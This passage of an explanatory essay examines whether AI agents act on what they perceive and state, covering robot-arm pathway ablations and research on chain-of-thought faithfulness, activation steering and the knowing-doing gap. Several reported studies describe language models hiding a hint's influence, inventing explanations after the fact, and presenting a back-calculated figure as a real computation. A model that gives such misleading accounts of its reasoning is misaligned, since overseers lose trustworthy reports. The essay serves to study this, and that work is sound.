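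in place of v. In a larger test with 500 attempts, this raised π0.5's success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. Its success on the original LIBERO tasks slipped from 96.7% to 95.2%. They had chosen the weight of 5 partly on attempts that were also in the larger test. On attempts that shared no task or starting position with those, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%.

The correction only amplifies information that is already there. It never helped the arm reach the barbecue sauce in this test, where the name tokens did not favor the sauce over other objects, and it did almost nothing for π0. The two pathways are also not fully separate, because the instruction tokens already contain information from the image when the movement tokens use them. All the experiments used one simulated arm.

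### What a success rate leaves open

A robot that reaches for missing objects can still do its job well. Suppose a robot on a production line picks and packs parts with 95% success. It may find each part by sight, or it may rely partly on parts being where they usually are. Either could produce that success rate. To find out which it does, someone would have to put the parts in unusual places and see where the hand goes.

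The experiments on π0.5 show that a high score can reveal little about how the arm chooses where to reach. With every object in its usual place, the arm went to the right object in 249 of 250 attempts when the direct pathway was cut, and in 213 of 250 when the grounding pathway was cut. Either pathway was usually enough by itself because the object was in the remembered place. This resembles the robot with a backup controller, whose release of the crate didn't depend on its camera. The direct pathway caused many of the failures once the object had moved, but a researcher who cut it only in the original scenes would conclude that it hardly mattered.

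The models that went to the same place whatever the instruction are more like the vacuum robot on a timer. LIBERO's designers chose where the soup would stand in both the demonstrations and the test. That choice is a common cause of the soup's location and the arm's habit of going there, so the two match in every standard test, even if the soup's location in the current image has no influence on where the arm goes.

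Most arms still respond to small changes. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in the Goal group, π0.5 reached all of those moved less than 20 centimetres from their usual place, 55% of those moved between 20 and 30 centimetres, and 24% of those moved further. Even π0, whose name tokens did not follow moved objects, reached 42.5% of the nearest objects and none of the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may select a familiar movement, which is then adjusted by what the camera shows near the gripper. If so, the image causes the details of the movement but does not determine its destination. An arm heading for the wrong object would then pass a test of sensitivity to details, like the one that separated the working gripper from the overheated one.

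### Irrational, or outside the conditions it was built for?

Russell and Norvig call the beetle's behaviour unsuccessful but do not call it irrational. They also allow designers to rely on assumptions. The designer of a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, for example, can assume that the lighting will always be right and that only parts will be on the belt. If someone puts a sandwich on the belt and the robot rejects it as a faulty part, we would probably blame the person who put it there. One could similarly defend the arm by saying that its engineers built it for kitchens where the soup doesn't move.

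This defence works better for the clock than for the arm. The clock in Australia was rational because it could not perceive that it had moved. The arm has two cameras, and their images show that the soup is somewhere else. Under the textbook definition, an ideal rational agent takes the best action for each percept history, and closing the gripper on the wrong object is not the best action given those images. We therefore don't need to appeal to causes to show that the arm falls short of an ideal rational agent. Whether the beetle also falls short depends on whether it can sense that the ball is gone.

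The definition may be too demanding for a real machine. Under Russell and Subramanian's standard, a machine only has to run the program that, of all those it can run, performs best on average across the environments it might meet. If objects never move in those environments, going to the remembered place works as well as looking for the object, and the arm is not at fault. If objects sometimes move, whether the arm is at fault depends on whether the same machine could run a better program.

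π0.5 could do better. With the direct pathway cut, it succeeded 196 times out of 200 in the original scenes, the same as before, and its successes with moved objects rose from 15 to 81. On these five tasks, the altered program therefore does better overall, however rarely the objects move. It is harder to show that π0 could do better, because cutting its direct pathway produced no successes with moved objects.

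What the builders intended also matters. The title of the paper that introduced π0.5 describes the model as having "open-world generalization", so it is hard to treat a can of soup in a new place as outside the conditions the model was built for. But the version in these tests had further training on LIBERO's demonstrations, where the soup was always in the same place. An engineer who wants the arm to find the soup would have to include demonstrations with the soup in different places.

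## A language model whose stated reasons may not drive its actions

Unlike a robot arm, a language model agent usually explains its actions. It reads an observation, such as an error message or a search result, writes out its reasoning, and then acts by calling a tool, such as a calculator or a computer command. The reasoning, called a chain of thought, comes between the observation and the action, so it is natural to assume that it also connects them.

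Suppose a user asks an agent to play a song, but the agent's only tool sets the volume. The agent writes that it has no way to play music and declines. The observation may have led to the reasoning, and the reasoning to the refusal. Or the network may have settled on refusing before it wrote anything, so that the reasoning and the refusal are both effects of a common cause. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) contrasts "think-then-act" models, whose reasoning is on the causal path to the decision, with "decide-then-explain" models, which output the decision first. A model that writes its reasoning first could still have made its decision before it started writing.

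*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two findings from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias in their reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues found that models sometimes gave final answers that did not depend on their reasoning. Researchers have since looked for the cause of a model's action by changing what it observes, what it has written, or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

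### Changing the observation

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. Models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran a similar test on 12 models with misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In 11.8% of these cases, neither the model's reasoning nor its answer acknowledged the hint. In more than half, the answer alone did not reveal the hint's influence.

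These percentages depend on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic method classed 69.7% of cases as faithful and another classed 82.6%.

If adding a hint changes the answer, the hint is a cause of the answer, but the reasoning may also affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint might slightly bias many steps of the reasoning and influence the answer that way. Researchers can look for this by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points and seeing where the answers start to shift. Stated reasons can also be misleading when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet answering "yes" to contradictory questions about which of two films came out first, and suggests that the model was justifying an answer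 it already favoured.

Agents can also fail to act on an observation that should change what they do. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In everyday digital tasks, such as managing email, the agents could read documentation for a command that returned the solution. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw this documentation in 97.5% of attempts but used the command in only 0.5%. In command-line tasks, three models came across the solution file in 79–81% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37–50%.

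Some agents may have avoided the file because using it looked like cheating, in which case they did respond to it. But other results suggest that many carried on with a routine. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a dedicated editing tool as well as a command line, the agents used a smaller share of the solutions they found. More reasoning raised that share. In the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found when set to reason briefly and 46% when set to reason at length.

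An observation can also influence an action in a way that has little to do with what the observation means. When a tool call fails, most agent software adds the call and the error message to the record and asks the model to continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured the effect on six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models were given four candidate calls, their average probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

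To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that acknowledged the call without reporting whether it had worked. Let L be the log-probability of making the failed call again. Then

L(after error) − L(before) = [L(after neutral) − L(before)] + [L(after error) − L(after neutral)].

The first bracket measures the effect of having the call in the record, and the second measures the effect of being told that it failed. The first effect accounted for 83% of the rise, so the models were mostly copying. They also responded to the error message, which made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code in a program-repair task. The tendency to copy was much stronger, though it was weaker in the larger models.

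Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made them repeat it more, because it returned them to the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. The observation therefore caused the repeated call much as the sound of a soprano's voice shatters the glass in Dretske's example, where the meaning of her words hardly matters.

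### Changing the written reasoning

An experimenter can test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its action by replacing one step and letting the model continue from there. *Project Ariadne* (2026) writes this as an intervention, do(sₖ = s′ₖ), where sₖ is the original step and s′ₖ contradicts it. The observation stays the same, so any systematic change in the action must come from the change in the reasoning text.

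Hao and colleagues gave three models 50 requests with predictable answers. For example, a list of the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century nearly always includes Einstein. They inserted into the model's reasoning an instruction to leave out the expected item, along with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a milder one (that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). They then asked the model why it had left the item out.

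| Model | Reason inserted | Lists with the expected item | Explanations that admitted the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Milder | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | Milder | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Milder | 14% | 14% |

Without an insertion, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists. The written reasoning can therefore greatly affect the answer. The later explanations were mostly invented, such as the claim that the list favoured scientists who did most of their work in the twentieth century.

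However, the inserted sentences were instructions as well as reasons. A model that obeys "avoid Einstein" may be following an order that happens to be in its reasoning, so its compliance doesn't show how much its ordinary reasoning contributes to its actions.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent, gpt-oss-20b, that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They took the description of one situation and attached part of the reasoning that the model itself had written in another, where it had moved in a different direction. When they then made the model choose, it gave the move that matched the attached reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in the described situation only 0.13 to 0.17.

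They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. The move it chose typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the reasoning text also stated a choice, the model's move had nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. But the move was not settled from the start. Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a random pick among the four directions.

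Added text could change the chosen move even when the model had a strong preference. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence recommending the model's second choice, the model switched every time if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in about 10% of cases.

### Changing the activations

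A drawback of editing the text is that the model may react to the altered words when it rereads them, even if it would otherwise have computed the answer another way. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text edits with changes inside the network. Their models followed chains of two to six made-up facts and wrote down each intermediate result. In one test, the researchers changed a written result. In the other, they left the text alone and replaced the activations at that step with activations from a run in which the step had a different result. They counted a success only if the final answer became the one that the new result implied.

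For Qwen3-4B, text edits succeeded 88.2% of the time and activation swaps 76.9%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how far a model relies on its stated steps. But imperfect swaps may explain part of the gap, because swapping the activations for the original fact, which certainly determines the answer, succeeded only 83% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its stated steps as the chains grew longer, with successful swaps falling from 68% at two steps to 30% at six.

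Anthropic's researchers have traced a case in which the stated calculation was not the real one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of features, units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped how the features influenced one another. They asked the model to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had calculated the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly. It worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.)

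When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" in the original model, the model moved away from 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, its reasoning ended at that answer instead. In an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the features showed the model computing the root, and it reached the right answer regardless of the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and does not explain why the model used the suggestion at all.

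Other researchers look for the decision before the reasoning begins, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something about a model from its activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) report that probes can predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will rationalise a hinted answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool. Just before the reasoning started, the probes scored above 0.9 for both models on two sets of tasks, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

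Esakkiraja and colleagues then changed the activations to test whether they cause the decision, which successful prediction alone doesn't show. They subtracted the average activations before other responses from the average before tool calls to get a vector, v. Adding a multiple of v to the activations makes the model more likely to call a tool, and subtracting it makes a call less likely. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and whether v was added or subtracted. A similar change using a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

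In one test case, the user asked for a song. Qwen3-4B declined to play it without the push. With the push, its reasoning changed to suit the action. It wrote that the user wanted the song and that the available tool set the volume, concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and made the call.

The reasoning may still have had an effect. The researchers kept applying the push while the model was writing, so some of its influence may have passed through the text. In one set of tasks, the push towards a tool call reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first, but only 29% when it answered directly. If the reasoning only described a decision already made, we would expect the two figures to be closer.

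How early a model decides also seems to depend on the model and the task. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that decides whether to intervene. When the model answered directly, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly from the activations at the end of the prompt. When the model reasoned first, the probe did little better than a prediction from the text alone until near the end of the reasoning, when its score rose to 0.976. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) suggests that some early signals are closer to a general tendency to call tools than to a decision. The software around an agent creates this tendency, and the content of a particular request can suppress it.

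Editing the activations that predict a decision can be a poor way to change it. In the grid, Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the model was from the activations at the last few tokens of its reasoning. But pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Replacing all the activations at one layer over the last 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases. Other edits might have worked better, but in this experiment a single written sentence had far more influence.

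### Knowing the right action and not taking it

Sometimes a model works out the right action and then takes a different one, which Schmied and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap. They tested for it with a gambling machine. The model had to calculate a score for each arm from its average reward and how often the model had tried it, then pull the arm with the highest score. *PaperGuide* (2026) uses a version with three arms and reports that Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly on 13.7% of its turns. On those turns, it chose the right arm only 41.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected by chance.

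The gap also affects decisions about when to use a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a model as needing a calculator for a problem if it got the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. When then offered a calculator, the models made the wrong choice about using it on 26.5% to 54.0% of problems. Llama-3.2-3B, the worst, failed to use a calculator it needed on 39% of problems and used one needlessly on another 15%.

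Cheng and colleagues could often tell from a model's activations whether it needed the calculator. When the model chose wrongly whether to call it, the activations usually still indicated the need correctly. Near the start of the model's response, the activation pattern that marked a need for the calculator was almost unrelated to the pattern that marked a coming call.

"Knowing" may be too strong a word for this, because a probe can detect a pattern that reflects how hard the problem is even if the rest of the network never uses it. The information is then present but has no effect on the action, as with the photosensor of the timer-driven vacuum robot.

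Okcu and colleagues use probes to estimate what the model believes about its situation, and infer from its past moves how much it values each possible state. They measure the belief-action gap as the expected value of the best move under those beliefs minus the expected value of the move the model makes. Suppose reaching a key is worth 1, and the probes indicate that the model believes there is a 90% chance the key is on its left and a 10% chance it is on its right. Moving left is then worth 0.9 and moving right 0.1, so a model that moves right has a gap of 0.8.

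The average gap was 0.467 when the model acted without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs without making the beliefs more accurate, since its position was harder to read with the probes afterwards. These estimates are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new situations, even after reasoning. In three cases, the model walked into a wall that it had correctly reported when asked separately.

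### Responding to evidence and rationalising

Some definitions of rationality don't require an agent's written reasoning to influence its actions. *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), lists four necessary conditions. A rational agent bases its decisions on what it perceives and on facts, avoids contradicting itself, ignores irrelevant context, and can rank its options and choose the best. An agent could meet all four even if its chain of thought had no effect on what it did.

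On this view, we should test the agent that declined to play a song by giving it a tool that plays songs. If it now plays the song, and its behavior changes in the same way with other requests and tools, it was responding to the lack of a suitable tool, whether or not its sentence about that lack affected its action. The small models that repeated a failed call do badly by this standard, and so do the agents that passed over complete solutions, unless they had some reason to avoid those solutions.

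Following a hint is harder to fault, because a professor's opinion is some evidence about the answer, and a model that can't calculate a cosine may do well to trust someone who has worked it out. On this view, Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake was to present a number it had derived from the suggested answer as though it had calculated the cosine, which made its report misleading but didn't make its reliance on the suggestion irrational.

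The opposing view is that an agent is only rationalising if the reasons it gives did not help cause its action. Most theorists of the basing relation hold that the basis of an action must be among its causes. If they are right, an agent cannot have acted on a reason that played no part in producing the action. On this view, the steered model's argument for setting the volume to 100 is a clear example of rationalising, because the experimenters know what made it call the tool.

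But a reason can cause an action even if the sentence stating it does not. The network may represent the fact that there is no tool for playing songs, and this may cause both the refusal and the sentence explaining it. Deleting the sentence would then not change the refusal, even though the explanation is true. Likewise, a person who brakes for a child and says so a moment later gives the true reason, though saying it did not cause the braking. Predicting a model's decision before it starts writing, as the early probes do, is therefore not enough to show that it is rationalising. An experimenter has to show that the fact cited in the explanation made no difference to the decision, or that something not cited caused it, as the experiments on the cosine and the steered tool calls do.

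This defence works best when the model can reach an answer without writing anything down. When a model needs its written intermediate results to reach an answer, as Qwen3-4B mostly did with its chains of facts, the text is part of how it responds to the evidence. If it ignored that text, it would usually choose badly as well as explain itself badly.

In *Against Coercion* (November 2026), the philosopher Sekatskaya describes a different gap between reasoning and acting. She argues that responsiveness to reasons and the ability to initiate action are "entirely decoupled" in digital systems. Any animal that can plan can also start acting by itself, because its ancestors had to find food and avoid predators long before they could think about reasons. A language model can produce a careful analysis and then do nothing until someone sends it another message. Sekatskaya concludes that the two abilities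 go together in animals because of evolution, and that the concept of agency doesn't require both. She expects the gap to narrow as companies run models continuously and let them monitor their surroundings.

Her point is about who starts the activity, but the knowing-doing gap appears after it has started. The model in the grid has a prompt and a set of possible moves and must pick one, yet it still sometimes walks into a wall it can report. The textbook definition doesn't require an agent to initiate anything, so a vacuum robot that waits for its sensor to read 1 can be perfectly rational.

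Sekatskaya requires only weak responsiveness to reasons, a notion from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent has it if, in at least some other situation, the mechanism behind its action would lead it to recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and to act on that reason. She thinks current models arguably show some of this already, for instance when they balance honesty against helpfulness. The model in the grid probably meets this low standard even when it walks into the wall, because the same mechanism takes it around walls on other turns. Weak responsiveness is therefore a property of the mechanism, and an agent can have it without acting on its reasons in a particular case.
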